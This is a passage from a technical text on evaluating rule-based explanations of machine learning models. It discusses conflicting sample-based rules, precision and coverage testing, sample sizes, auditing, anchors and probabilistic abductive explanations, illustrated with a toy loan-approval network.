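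These rules are far shorter than most of the proved rules for neural networks, which often keep more than half of the features. The models and datasets differ, but the rules are also shorter partly because a sample of 10,000 rows contains far fewer possible counterexamples than the whole input space.

### When sample-based rules contradict each other

Rules that are sufficient over a sample can contradict each other on new inputs. In the loan sample, "x1 = 1, therefore approve" explains the approval of (1, 1, 1, 0), and "x3 = 0, therefore refuse" explains the refusal of (0, 1, 0, 1). Both rules are sufficient over the six applicants. But a new applicant, (1, 0, 0, 0), has a steady income and no guarantor, so both rules apply and give opposite answers. The network refuses this applicant, so the approval rule is wrong. Both rules also apply to (1, 1, 0, 0), whom the network approves, so the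 refusal rule is wrong too.

Two rules proved over the same domain can't conflict on any input in it. If one rule guaranteed approval for an input and the other guaranteed refusal, the network would have to assign that input both classes, but it assigns each input only one. The same argument applies to samples, so the two loan rules never conflict on the six applicants. They conflict only on inputs outside their domain.

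Neighbourhood rules have the same limitation, since each instance has its own neighbourhood. At ε = 0.4, the rule "x1 = 1, therefore approve" is proved for (1, 1, 1, 0), but the network refuses every input within 0.4 of (1, 0, 0, 0). Both proofs are correct, but a user who sees the first rule without its radius will wrongly apply it to the applicant (1, 0, 0, 0).

A conflict between two rules is more serious if an input that satisfies both can occur. In an example from Cooper and Amgoud, a mouse is classed as a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle is classed as a non-mammal because it lays eggs. The platypus does both, so one of the rules must fail on a real animal. A conflict over animals that have feathers and produce milk would matter less, because no such animals exist.

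Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier, in *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations* (2023), prove that no choice of irreducible rules can always avoid such conflicts. They consider two requirements. "Success" means that every instance in the sample gets at least one explanation, and "coherence" means that explanations for different classes never apply to the same input. No method that returns only irreducible sample-based rules can guarantee both. A later paper, Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, contains a proof that needs only three rows with two features:

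| First feature | Second feature | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 0 | B |
| 0 | 0 | C |

The only irreducible rule for the first row is "the second feature is 1", because the first feature has the same value in the third row. By the same reasoning, the only irreducible rule for the second row is "the first feature is 1". Both rules apply to (1, 1), so a method has to accept the conflict or leave one of the two rows unexplained.

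Conflicts are also common in practice. In 2023, Amgoud and colleagues listed every possible input for five small datasets, sampled part of the list, and computed all the irreducible rules from the sample. The table shows the percentage of rules that conflicted with no other rule.

| Share of inputs sampled | Adult | Diabetes | Lending | Titanic | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
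| 50% | 0.52 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 3.48 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 7.78 | 13.18 | 13.76 | 16.39 | 2.84 |
| 93.75% | 50.48 | 60.36 | 66.66 | 50.74 | 38.96 |

A real dataset contains a far smaller share of the possible inputs than even the first row. But the test counted conflicts on every combination of features, including impossible ones. Amgoud and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs may occupy only a small part of the space, in which case many of these conflicts would never arise.

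### Removing the conflicts

One way to avoid conflicting rules is to give up success, the requirement that every instance get an explanation. The 2023 paper treats rules as arguments that attack each other when they conflict. It forms sets of compatible rules to which no other rule can be added without a conflict, selects some of these sets, and keeps only the rules that belong to every selected set. Selecting all the sets keeps only the rules that conflict with no other rule, and this explained none of the instances in any of the five datasets. Selecting the sets with the most rules explained between 40% and 60% of instances. Selecting the sets that apply to the most instances explained 96% in the recidivism data but only 14% in the Adult data. A bank that must give every applicant an explanation could not use any of these versions.

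Amgoud and colleagues (2024) give up irreducibility instead and propose two main methods. The first finds "irrefutable" explanations, which are rules that don't conflict with any other rule sufficient over the sample, even one with unnecessary conditions. On a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features, a minimal irrefutable explanation for classifying the antelope as a mammal had 14 conditions. The second method trains a decision tree that agrees with the model on every row, then explains the tree over the whole input space. Since all the rules come from one tree and one domain, they can't conflict. With this method, the antelope's explanation had one condition, "gives milk".

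Both methods guarantee an explanation for every row without conflicts, but the explanations may still be false of the model. A tree that tests only for a guarantor classifies all six loan applicants correctly. Its rules, "guarantor, therefore approve" and "no guarantor, therefore refuse", never conflict. But the network refuses applicant (0, 0, 1, 0), who has only a guarantor, and approves applicant (1, 1, 0, 0), who has none. The 2024 paper acknowledges that the tree and the model may disagree outside the dataset.

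The irrefutable method does no better here. Three irreducible rules explain refusals in the sample: "no guarantor", "no income but savings", and "no income and no property". A rule for (1, 1, 1, 0) conflicts with none of them exactly when it includes both income and the guarantor. But "income and a guarantor, therefore approve" is not sufficient for the network, which refuses (1, 0, 1, 0). The 2023 paper describes coherent explanations as correct, which is too strong, because two rules can both be wrong without ever conflicting, although a conflict does prove that at least one is wrong.

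## How is a rule tested on other samples?

Two rules that never conflict can still both be wrong about the network. To find out, we can try each rule on inputs that played no part in choosing it:

1. Take samples from the population in which people will use the rule. None of them should have helped to train the network or choose the rule.
2. If the instance is among them, leave it out. It always meets its own rule's conditions and has the rule's class, so it would count as a success for any rule.
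3. Find the samples that meet the rule's conditions.
4. Run the network on these samples and count how many get the rule's class.
5. If the samples have true labels, count how many of the covered ones have the rule's class as their label.

### Four measures

Suppose a bank tests the rule "income and a guarantor, therefore approve" on 200 past applicants, of whom the network approves 120. Fifty of the 200 have both an income and a guarantor. The network approves 47 of these and refuses the other three, who have neither savings nor property. Forty-five of the 50 repaid their loans, and the bank treats repayment as the true label "approve".

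| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 50 of 200 applicants | 25% |
| Precision | 47 of 50 covered applicants | 94% |
| Label accuracy | 45 of 50 covered applicants | 90% |
| Share of the class covered | 47 of 120 approvals | 39% |

Precision tests the rule as an explanation, because the rule is a statement about the network. Label accuracy also depends on how accurate the network is. If the network approves people who then default, even a perfect explanation of those approvals will have low label accuracy.

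A rule's precision should also be compared with a baseline. The network refuses nine of the 16 possible 0/1 inputs, so a rule with no conditions that always gives "refuse" has a precision of 56%. If the network refused 95% of a bank's applicants, a rule for refusal with 95% precision would be no better than one with no conditions.

Papers use "coverage" for both the first and the last row of the table, and the two can differ a lot. Over the 16 inputs, the rule "income and savings, therefore approve" has a coverage of 25% and a precision of 100%, but it covers four of the seven approvals, or 57%. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) divides by the number of images that show the behaviour under study. A few of its explanations covered a large part of a behaviour, while most applied to only a few images. Pooling the images from several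 behaviours sharply lowered the coverage of individual explanations, only because there were more images to divide by.

*Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs* (2025) uses "covering" for the share of samples in the predicted class that meet a rule's conditions, and "error" for the share of samples from other classes that meet them. Calculating precision from these two numbers also requires knowing how common each class is. For example, if a rule for approval has a covering of 60% and an error of 2%, its precision is 97% when the network approves half of all applicants. When the network approves only 5%, the precision is 61%, because rejected applicants now far outnumber approved ones.

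### Testing a proved rule

If a solver has proved a rule over all feature combinations, the rule's precision is 100% on any set of samples, and step 4 is unnecessary. An exception would mean that the proof was flawed, for example because of a rounding error or a mistake in the constraints. The bank still has to measure coverage, because the proof doesn't show how many applicants meet the conditions. It also needs labels to find out whether the network is right about those applicants.

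A rule proved over a narrower domain needs no precision test inside that domain, but the domain may contain hardly any samples. For example, "steady income, therefore approve" is a proved rule for the applicant (1, 1, 1, 0) when each feature can vary by at most 0.4. With this limit as a condition, the rule covers none of the other 15 inputs made of 0s and 1s. Without it, the rule covers seven of them, but the network approves only four.

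A rule that fixes real-valued features at exact values can have coverage close to zero, even if it has been proved over the whole input space.

### How many samples a test needs

Of the 50 applicants the rule covered, 47 were approved, a precision of 94%, but the precision in the whole population could easily be higher or lower. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a percentage, gives a range of about 84% to 98% at 95% confidence. For the coverage of 25%, the range is about 20% to 31%.

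Showing that a rule has very few exceptions takes many more samples. If the rule's true precision were 99%, the chance of seeing no exception among n covered samples would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. A bank that finds no exception among 299 covered applicants can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, that the rule's precision is above 99%. Allowing one exception raises the number of applicants needed to 473.

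Samples that the rule does not cover contribute nothing to this count, so a narrow rule needs a very large dataset.

| Precision to show | Covered samples, no exceptions | Total at 25% coverage | Total at 1% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 90% | 29 | 116 | 2,900 |
| above 95% | 59 | 236 | 5,900 |
| above 99% | 299 | 1,196 | 29,900 |
| above 99.9% | 2,995 | 11,980 | 299,500 |

No finite number of samples can show that a rule's precision is exactly 100%, but a proof can, and for "income and savings, therefore approve" the proof takes two lines. To show by sampling that a rule fails for fewer than one in a million covered applicants, the bank would need to test about three million of them without finding an exception.

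Anyone who can query the network can get covered samples more easily by generating inputs that meet the rule's conditions. The anchors method estimates precision this way. The estimate then applies to the generated inputs, which may not resemble real applicants.

### Testing on the data that chose the rule

In the sample of six loan applicants from the previous section, the rule "if the applicant has a guarantor, approve" is sufficient. Of the ten 0/1 inputs outside the sample, five have a guarantor, and the network approves two of those five. The rule's precision is therefore 100% on the sample used to find it and 40% on the other inputs.

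The bias also affects methods that choose the highest-scoring rule without requiring a perfect score. Suppose a program compares 100 rules, each with a true precision of 90% and each covering a different set of 20 samples. Each rule has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of having no exceptions among its samples, so around 12 of the 100 will have a perfect score. The program will almost certainly return one of these, and that rule's precision on new samples will still be 90%.

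*RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) measured the gap for rules extracted from ensembles of decision trees. An existing method, RuleCOSI+, selects rules partly by how well they do on the training data, then reports their label accuracy on the same data. More than 70% of its rules had a reported accuracy of 100%. For rules that applied to between one and nine held-out samples, the reported accuracy was about 20 percentage points too high on average.

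One of the datasets records whether freezing removed the warts of 90 patients. The rule "treated within about eight months and aged 50 or under, therefore success" was right for all 33 training patients it covered and for six of seven held-out patients. A rule for failure was right for all 22 training patients it covered and for six of eight held-out patients. These counts are too small to show much about either rule, but the gap between training and held-out accuracy was similar across 23 datasets. Obregon attributes the gap to selection but notes that the experiments did not isolate this cause. A new method that adjusts the stated figures for small samples cut the gap to about 13 points.

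Whether the test data must be new depends on the measure. A solver derives a rule from the network's weights without using samples, so even the training data can give a reasonable estimate of the rule's coverage. Label accuracy on the training data would be too high, because training fitted the network to those labels.

An untested rule can look perfect if the instance it explains is left among the test samples. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) extracts rules from a neural network that classifies time series, and scores them on test samples. For one recording from ECG200, a dataset of 200 heartbeats, an anchor with two conditions had a coverage of 0.20 and a precision of 0.90. Another rule, derived from the feature weights of a tool called LIME, had 36 conditions, a coverage of 0.02 and a precision of 1.00. The paper's program picked the second rule as the best because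 it ranks rules by precision first.

The test set was a quarter of the data, or 50 recordings, so a rule with a coverage of 0.02 covers only one recording, which must be the one being explained. Without that recording, the anchor is right for eight of nine recordings, and no recordings are left to test the "best" rule. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* also describes choosing its program's settings by their score on the test set, which tends to make the reported scores too high.

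### Consistency and sufficiency

So far, each test has concerned one rule. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, test an explainer, meaning a program that gives an explanation for every input. They define two scores for an instance and average each over the population:

- Consistency is the share of inputs with the instance's class among those that receive the same explanation.
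- Sufficiency is the share of inputs with the instance's class among those to which the explanation applies, whatever explanation they receive themselves.

For rules, the measure called "sufficiency" is the same as precision, so it can take any value up to 100%. An explainer can have 100% consistency but lower precision. Suppose an explainer gives the explanation "income and a guarantor" to each of the three approved 0/1 inputs that have both. Consistency is 100%, because all three get the same class. Precision is 75%, because the rule also covers a fourth input, the refused applicant (1, 0, 1, 0).

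Consistency is informative only if the explanation leaves out the class. If the explanation includes "therefore approve", two inputs with the same explanation automatically have the same class.

Designers can also build a model that guarantees consistency. *DISCRET* (Wu, Keoliya and colleagues, 2024) predicts how much a treatment would help a person. It writes a rule for the person, retrieves the training samples that meet it, and calculates the prediction from those samples alone. The same rule always retrieves the same samples and so gives the same prediction. Consistency was close to 100% on every dataset, while Anchors and other explainers applied to an ordinary neural network mostly scored very low. The design doesn't guarantee precision, because someone who meets another person's rule may receive a different rule and a different prediction.

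### Estimating the scores from samples

To estimate either score, Dasgupta and colleagues take n samples and obtain the model's class and an explanation for each. For sample i, let N be the number of samples to which its explanation applies, and S the number of those that have the same class as sample i. Both counts include sample i itself, so its score is

(S − 1) / (N − 1), or 0 if N = 1.

The estimate is the average of these scores. For consistency, N counts only the samples that received the same explanation.

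In one example, the anchors method was used to explain why a model predicted that a 38-year-old farm worker in the Adult census data earns at most $50,000. The method was run twice, with precision thresholds of 0.5 and 0.95, and both rules were checked on about 16,000 held-out people.

| Threshold | People covered | Model gives the same class | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,438 | 7,049 | 95% | about 45% |
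| 0.95 | 1,690 | 1,655 | 98% | about 10% |

With this many people, the three-point difference is too large to be due to chance. The stricter rule has a lower error rate, but it applies to fewer than a quarter as many people. Subtracting the instance makes no visible difference here, although it did for the heartbeat.

A score of 0 for N = 1 means that the estimate is too low whenever some explanations apply to nobody else in the sample. Dasgupta and colleagues prove a limit on the error. Let p(π) be the share of inputs that receive explanation π, and q(π) the share to which it applies. Then

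mean squared error ≤ 4/n + (Σ p(π) · e^(−(n−1)·q(π)))².

The first term comes from random variation and shrinks as n grows. The bracket bounds the bias from explanations that apply to no other sample. With 1,000 samples, if every explanation applies to 1% of inputs, the bracket is less than 0.0001 and the typical error is at most about 6 percentage points. If every explanation applies to only 0.1% of inputs, the estimate can be 37 points too low on average, even if every rule is perfect.

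They confirmed this with decision trees that served as both model and explainer, so the true scores were 100%. With a tree of 64 leaves, a small sample gave an accurate estimate. With 2,048 leaves, the estimate reached only 90% after 4,300 samples. The formula predicts a similar bias, with an expected estimate of 88% if all the leaves were equally common.

The same bias complicates their comparison of four explainers for a model that classifies movie reviews. Each explainer highlights words in a review, and the scores are averages over samples of 1,000 reviews.

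| Words highlighted | Consistency | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| An anchor | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All the words | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The order of the first three rows is sensible, since the first word of a review usually has little to do with the model's judgment. But explanations that highlight every word are trivially sufficient, so their true score is 1, and they score 0 only because no two reviews had the same words. The anchors' score of 0.61 is also lowered both by rules that failed and by rules that applied to no other review. It would be more informative to report separately the share of instances whose rules covered at least one other sample and the precision among those instances.

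### Explanations that samples cannot check

A better formula would not solve the problem of explanations that never repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this with two explainers for a model that puts half of an infinite set of inputs in each class:

1. The first explainer gives every input its own explanation, which applies to nothing else. Its consistency and precision are both 100%.
2. The second divides the inputs into pairs with opposite classes and gives both members of a pair the same explanation. Both scores are 50%.
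3. A finite random sample has zero probability of containing both members of any pair. Either explainer therefore produces a list in which every explanation is different, and nobody can tell from the list which explainer produced it.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, extend the analysis to explanations that apply to regions of a continuous space, such as anchors on real-valued features. An auditor, who might be a group of job applicants pooling the decisions and explanations a company gave them, wants to estimate how many explanations have an error rate above some limit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of samples required is roughly inversely proportional to the smallest coverage of any explanation. They also give a method that needs no more samples than this, apart from factors that depend on the accuracy required. It splits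 the samples into two groups and uses the second to check the explanations given for the first.

They expect that anchors can be audited on tables with few features but not on images. An image anchor applies to pictures that combine some pixels of the original with parts of other photos, and hardly any real photo looks like that. They conclude that an auditor of complex models needs access to more than a list of decisions and explanations.

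More access would avoid both results. An auditor who can query the model can generate inputs that meet a rule's conditions, and one who has the weights can use a solver to look for a proof, which requires no other samples. Even then, an accurate explanation can mislead by what it leaves out, as in the example of Lisa's university admission.

### The same rule in another population

The rule "income and a guarantor, therefore approve" has a precision of 75% over the 16 inputs. It is wrong only for applicants with neither savings nor property, so its precision rises to 100% in a town where everyone with a steady income also has savings. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of a system that explains how a model recognizes animals. The system might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America, but not in Australia.

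They also split the Adult data into two artificial populations. Each person who earned at most $50,000 had a 75% chance of going into the first, and each person who earned more had a 25% chance. They compared four explainers, rounding the SHAP scores to one decimal place because exact scores almost never repeat and so can't be checked for consistency. Anchors had the highest consistency in the first population, at 0.93, and SHAP had the highest in the second, at 0.89. A bank that starts lending to a new group of customers therefore has to repeat its tests, except for the precision of rules proved over a domain that includes the new customers.

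### Testing a set of rules for a graph network

Some methods combine the explanations of many predictions into a set of rules for the whole model, so they need a way to score the set. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, do this for a simple graph network, a model for items connected by links. One of their datasets, Cora, has 2,708 scientific papers in seven subject areas, linked by citations. The input for each paper is a list showing which of 1,433 words it contains. The network scores each subject for a paper by adding weighted contributions from the words in that paper and in papers up to two links away.

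Since the score is a plain sum, finding an abductive explanation doesn't require a solver. To test whether a set of words is sufficient, their program checks the worst case for each rival subject. It deletes every word outside the set that favours the predicted subject over that rival, and keeps every word that favours the rival. If the predicted subject never scores below any rival, the set is sufficient. The domain includes only deletions, so the guarantee doesn't cover papers with added words. Half of the explanations on Cora had 32 or fewer conditions, but the longest had 2,426.

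The program then turns each explanation into a list of facts such as "this word appears in the explanation, in a paper one link away". It trains a decision tree to predict the class the network assigns from these facts, and each path through the tree becomes a rule. The comparison method, LogicXGNN, builds its rules from the structure around each item and the network's internal values.

Fidelity is the share of test items for which the rules predict the same class as the network. Every item follows exactly one path, so fidelity is the average precision of the rules, weighted by the number of test items each rule covers. In the table, AXSGC is Cavalcante and Rocha's method.

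| Dataset | Fidelity, AXSGC | Fidelity, LogicXGNN | Rules, AXSGC | Rules, LogicXGNN | Top ten rules cover, AXSGC | Top ten rules cover, LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes | 100% | 100% | 6 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Cora | 90.7% | 78.6% | 77 | 318 | 79.8% | 34.6% |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 76.6% | 72 | 445 | 85.5% | 20.4% |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 69.7% | 31 | 153 | 98.8% | 53.4% |

BAShapes is an artificial graph in which small house-shaped groups are attached to a larger network. A single rule with two conditions covers 280 of its 700 items and assigns them all to the larger network. On Cora, ten of the 77 rules cover about four fifths of the papers. Coverage is calculated on every item in the dataset, including those the tree learned from, while fidelity is calculated only on test items.

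Fidelity can be high even when some rules are weak, because a rule that covers few items hardly affects the average. Fidelity also differs from label accuracy. The network classifies 74.4% of the test papers in Cora correctly, and the rules disagree with it on 9.3%, so the rules' accuracy could be from about 65% to 84%.

Cavalcante and Rocha acknowledge that the combined rules, unlike the explanations they come from, are not guaranteed to be sufficient. A more serious problem is that the conditions refer to a paper's abductive explanation instead of its words. To check whether a rule covers a new paper, the program must first compute that paper's explanation, which requires the network's prediction. Nobody can therefore use the rule to predict how the network will classify a paper it has not yet classified. The high fidelity may also be partly circular, because the program chose the words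 in each explanation to support the class that the tree then has to predict.

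## What is gained and lost when a rule may have exceptions?

Proved rules for neural networks often fix more than half of the features, because they must exclude every counterexample, however rare. A rule that may fail for, say, 5% of the inputs it covers can usually be much shorter. The anchors method estimates the share of failures by sampling, while probabilistic abductive explanations define it by counting inputs.

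### How the anchors method searches for a rule

An anchor is a rule that is true of the instance and whose precision is at least a threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Since nobody can compute precision exactly for an arbitrary model, they only require it to reach τ with high probability, and in their experiments they allowed a 5% chance of error. Among the rules that pass, they prefer the one with the highest coverage.

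Both quantities refer to a perturbation distribution, which is a way of generating variations on the instance. For a table, the program keeps the values that the rule fixes and copies all the others together from a random row of a dataset. For text it replaces words outside the rule, and for images it pastes another picture over the parts outside the rule. The search then works as follows:

1. Start with the rule that has no conditions.
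2. Form candidates by adding one more condition that is true of the instance.
3. Use samples to find the ten candidates with the highest precision, and keep those.
4. If a kept candidate passes the threshold, save it as the answer, unless an earlier answer has at least as much coverage.
5. Extend the kept candidates again, ignoring any whose coverage is no higher than the saved answer's, and stop when no candidates are left.

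Step 5 loses nothing, because adding conditions can only lower coverage.

The applicant (1, 1, 1, 0) has income, savings and a guarantor but no property. If the perturbation distribution gives all 0/1 inputs equal weight, then in the first round income, savings and the guarantor each have a precision of 62.5% as one-condition rules, and "no property" has 25%. A program that kept only one candidate might pick the guarantor. Adding income or savings would then raise precision to only 75%, so the program would need a third condition to reach the threshold, and the resulting rule would cover 12.5% of inputs. A program that keeps ten candidates also extends "income" and finds "income and savings", which reaches the threshold and covers 25%.

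Most of the computation goes into step 3. Ribeiro and colleagues treat it as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines with as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, its unknown precision is the payout rate, and each play is one run of the model. Their algorithm, KL-LUCB, maintains a confidence interval for every candidate. To find the best one, it repeatedly samples the candidate with the highest average so far and, among the others, the one with the highest upper limit. It stops when the second candidate's upper limit is at most 0.1 above the first's lower limit. The version that picks the best ten works similarly.

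The rule "no property" would get few samples, since its upper limit soon falls below the others. No number of samples could separate the three rules tied at 62.5%, but the tolerance of 0.1 lets the algorithm stop anyway. A rule whose true precision is very close to τ causes a similar difficulty, because the program continues sampling until the whole interval lies on one side of τ.

Ribeiro and colleagues checked their anchors on held-out data from three datasets. The table gives the averages for a neural network with two layers of 50 units and for an ensemble of 400 trees.

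| Dataset | Precision, network | Coverage, network | Precision, trees | Coverage, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.6% | 7.6% | 96.2% | 9.7% |
| Recidivism | 93.4% | 1.1% | 94.8% | 4.8% |
| Lending | 96.7% | 16.6% | 99.3% | 28.4% |

Precision is close to the threshold throughout, though slightly below it for recidivism. Coverage is the weaker result, especially for the network. The average anchor for the recidivism network applies to about one person in 90.

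Anchors can also be long. In one example from the Adult data, a model gave a man a 57% probability of earning over $50,000, so almost any change to his record altered the prediction. His anchor had nine of the twelve possible conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that such a rule shows little except that the instance is near a decision boundary.

### The text version and a faster search

In an earlier version of the method, presented in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin looked for the shortest rule above the threshold instead of maximizing coverage. They reasoned that shorter rules are easier to read and tend to cover more. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023), the published software for text still looks for the shortest rule by default, because calculating coverage takes a lot of computation and requires a collection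 of texts.

The software also changes texts differently from the method described in 2018. That method replaces words with similar ones so that the sentences stay coherent. By default, the software replaces each word outside the rule with a meaningless placeholder, with probability 1/2. A precision of 97% therefore means that the model gives the same class to 97% of texts in which about half of the words outside the rule are blanked out, and few reviews look like these texts.

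Lopardo and colleagues then tested whether the method finds the right words for linear classifiers, where the right words are known. These classifiers add up weighted word counts and predict "positive" if the total is above zero. They prove that a close approximation of the method adds the words with the largest positive contributions first and never includes a word that counts against the prediction. Experiments with the real software on three sets of reviews agreed with this, but less closely when the classifier was confident. In such cases many short rules pass the threshold, and the software picks one at random, so two runs on the same review can give different explanations.

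The method is slow when each run of the model takes a lot of computation. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026; first posted in 2025) saves time by reusing earlier work. Each time it explains an input from scratch, it also stores a rough rule for that input, with a precision of about 80%. For a new input, it looks up the most similar stored one. If the two are similar enough, it takes the stored rule and replaces each condition with the closest feature of the new input. For example, "best" in one review might become "nice" in another. *MAnchors* then adds conditions as usual until the rule reaches 95% precision.

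With Llama 3 8B, a small language model, judging the sentiment of film reviews, this cut the average time per explanation from 513 to 59 seconds, making it 8.7 times as fast. The speed-up was 1.7 to 2.1 times for the tree ensembles, small neural network and image classifier. The rules for Llama grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions, and their coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. A poorly matched stored rule brings in conditions that do little for the new input, so the search has to add others to compensate. The experiments also allowed a 0.6 chance of missing the threshold, compared with 0.05 in the original. By the paper's own definition, that guarantees a precision of 95% with only 40% confidence.

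### Counting the exceptions

A probabilistic abductive explanation replaces the sampled estimate with an exact share. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, define it as a set of features X that meets two requirements:

1. Among all inputs that agree with the instance on X, the model gives at least a share δ the same class as the instance.
2. No proper subset of X meets the first requirement.

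The threshold δ has the same role as τ, but every combination of values counts equally. If δ is 1, the definition gives ordinary abductive explanations. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes relevant sets as a link between anchors and proved rules.

With δ = 0.6, "steady income, therefore approve" is an explanation for the applicant (1, 1, 1, 0), because the network approves five of the eight inputs with x1 = 1. But allowing exceptions does not always make a rule shorter. At δ = 0.7 no single condition is enough, and the explanations are {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}. Each has two conditions, as many as the proved rule, but the second and third are wrong for a quarter of the inputs they cover.

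Allowing exceptions can shorten rules more for larger models. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) tested binarized neural networks, whose weights and hidden units can only be −1 or 1. Rules with exceptions had one third to two thirds fewer conditions than abductive explanations.

The looser requirement makes the exact problem harder. A solver can refute a sufficient rule by finding one counterexample, but to decide whether a rule holds for 95% of inputs, it has to count them. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) proves that for any δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1, deciding whether a set of at most k features meets the first requirement is NP^PP-complete. "NP" corresponds to choosing the features, and "PP" to answering questions like "do more than half of the inputs get this class?". NP^PP contains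 the whole polynomial hierarchy, including the second level, where the search for a smallest rule without exceptions belongs. The proof is for Boolean circuits, which neural networks can simulate.

Approximating the smallest size is also hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any fixed number between 0 and 1. For small α, even that guarantee would be hardly better than returning all the features. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) reports that finding a smallest set is NP-hard even for decision trees.

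These results concern exact shares and smallest rules, but estimating the precision of a given rule is easy. About 740 random inputs are enough to get within five percentage points at 95% confidence, regardless of how many features the model has. Anchors is practical because it uses such estimates and doesn't guarantee the best possible rule.

### A true condition can lower precision

Adding a condition to a sufficient rule always leaves it sufficient, but adding one to a rule with exceptions can lower its precision. "Steady income, therefore approve" has a precision of 5/8. If we add "no property", which is also true of the applicant, the rule covers four inputs and the network approves only two of them, so the precision falls to 1/2. The extra condition excludes the applicant who has no savings but gets the loan through a guarantor and property.

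This causes trouble for the deletion algorithm. The table shows one pass for (1, 1, 1, 0) with δ = 0.6.

| Feature tested | Remaining conditions | Precision | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2 = 1, x3 = 1, x4 = 0 | 50% | keep x1 |
| x2 | x1 = 1, x3 = 1, x4 = 0 | 50% | keep x2 |
| x3 | x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x4 = 0 | 100% | drop x3 |
| x4 | x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | 100% | drop x4 |

The result is {x1, x2}, but either condition alone would pass with 62.5%. The algorithm kept x1 while "no property" was still in the rule and lowering its precision. With proved rules, a condition that is needed at one step stays needed as others are removed, so one pass is enough. One pass is not enough here, although the general algorithm in the 2022 paper by Izza and colleagues makes only one. A second pass would drop x1 and return "savings, therefore approve".

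We can repeat the removal passes until we can't remove any single condition. Izza and colleagues call the result "locally minimal". For monotone models such as the loan network, *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that if any smaller subset of the conditions passes the test, so does one with a single condition removed, so a locally minimal rule is truly minimal. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) proves the same for linear models when the features are independent but their values are not equally likely.

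For other models, even repeated passes can fail to find a shorter rule. Suppose a model has two features with values 1, 2 and 3, and predicts class A if both are 1 or neither is. At the input (1, 1), the rule with both conditions has a precision of 1, a rule with only one of them has 1/3, and the rule with no conditions has 5/9. If the minimum precision δ is 0.5, the program can't remove either condition on its own, but it could remove both together.

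A program may have to check every subset of a rule to be certain that the rule is minimal. Locally minimal rules that are not minimal seem to be rare in practice. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva cite experiments on decision trees in which 99.8% of the locally minimal rules were minimal.

### Checking anchors by counting

Counting can also test the precision that the anchors software reports. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues did this in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019) for binarized networks, because such networks can be written exactly as logical formulas. They trained one network, with about 25 units per layer, on each of the Adult, Lending and recidivism datasets. For each rule, they combined the network, the rule's conditions and a description of valid inputs into one formula. The rule's precision is the fraction of the formula's solutions that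 have the rule's class.

Exact counting was too slow even for these small networks, so they used an approximate counter. Formally, it guarantees only that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth with 80% probability. But earlier studies found typical errors of about 4%, which is small compared with the differences in this test.

They computed anchors for 300 random inputs from each test set, with τ = 0.95. The software reported an average precision of about 0.99 on all three datasets. The table shows the average difference between the reported and counted values.

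| Dataset | All inputs | Inputs near the instance |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |

If nearly all the differences are overestimates, the average anchor on the Adult data held for only about 65% of the inputs it covered. Narodytska and colleagues conclude that the reported values are somewhat optimistic, and unrealistically high for some datasets.

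"Near the instance" is loosely defined. It includes every input that meets the anchor's conditions and differs from the instance in at most half of the remaining features. If ten features are free and each has five possible values, about four fifths of the inputs that differ in at most five features differ in exactly five. The count therefore mostly reflects inputs that differ from the instance as much as the definition allows. The test does not measure how well anchors hold for inputs that differ in only one or two features.

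### Do the two numbers measure the same thing?

A defender of anchors can reply that the test used the wrong distribution. Counting weights every combination of values equally, including a woman whose relationship status is "husband". The anchors software copies values from real rows, where such combinations are rare. Both numbers can then be correct, because they are measured over different distributions.

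The loan network shows how far apart the answers can be. Koriche and colleagues use a family of distributions that ranges from uniform to tightly concentrated around the instance. In effect, each free feature differs from the applicant's value with some probability q. For (1, 1, 1, 0), the precision of "steady income, therefore approve" is then

(1 − q)(1 + q²).

At q = 0.5, which is uniform counting, this is 62.5%. It rises to about 80% at q = 0.25 and 95.2% at q = 0.05, so the same rule about the same network now passes as an anchor.

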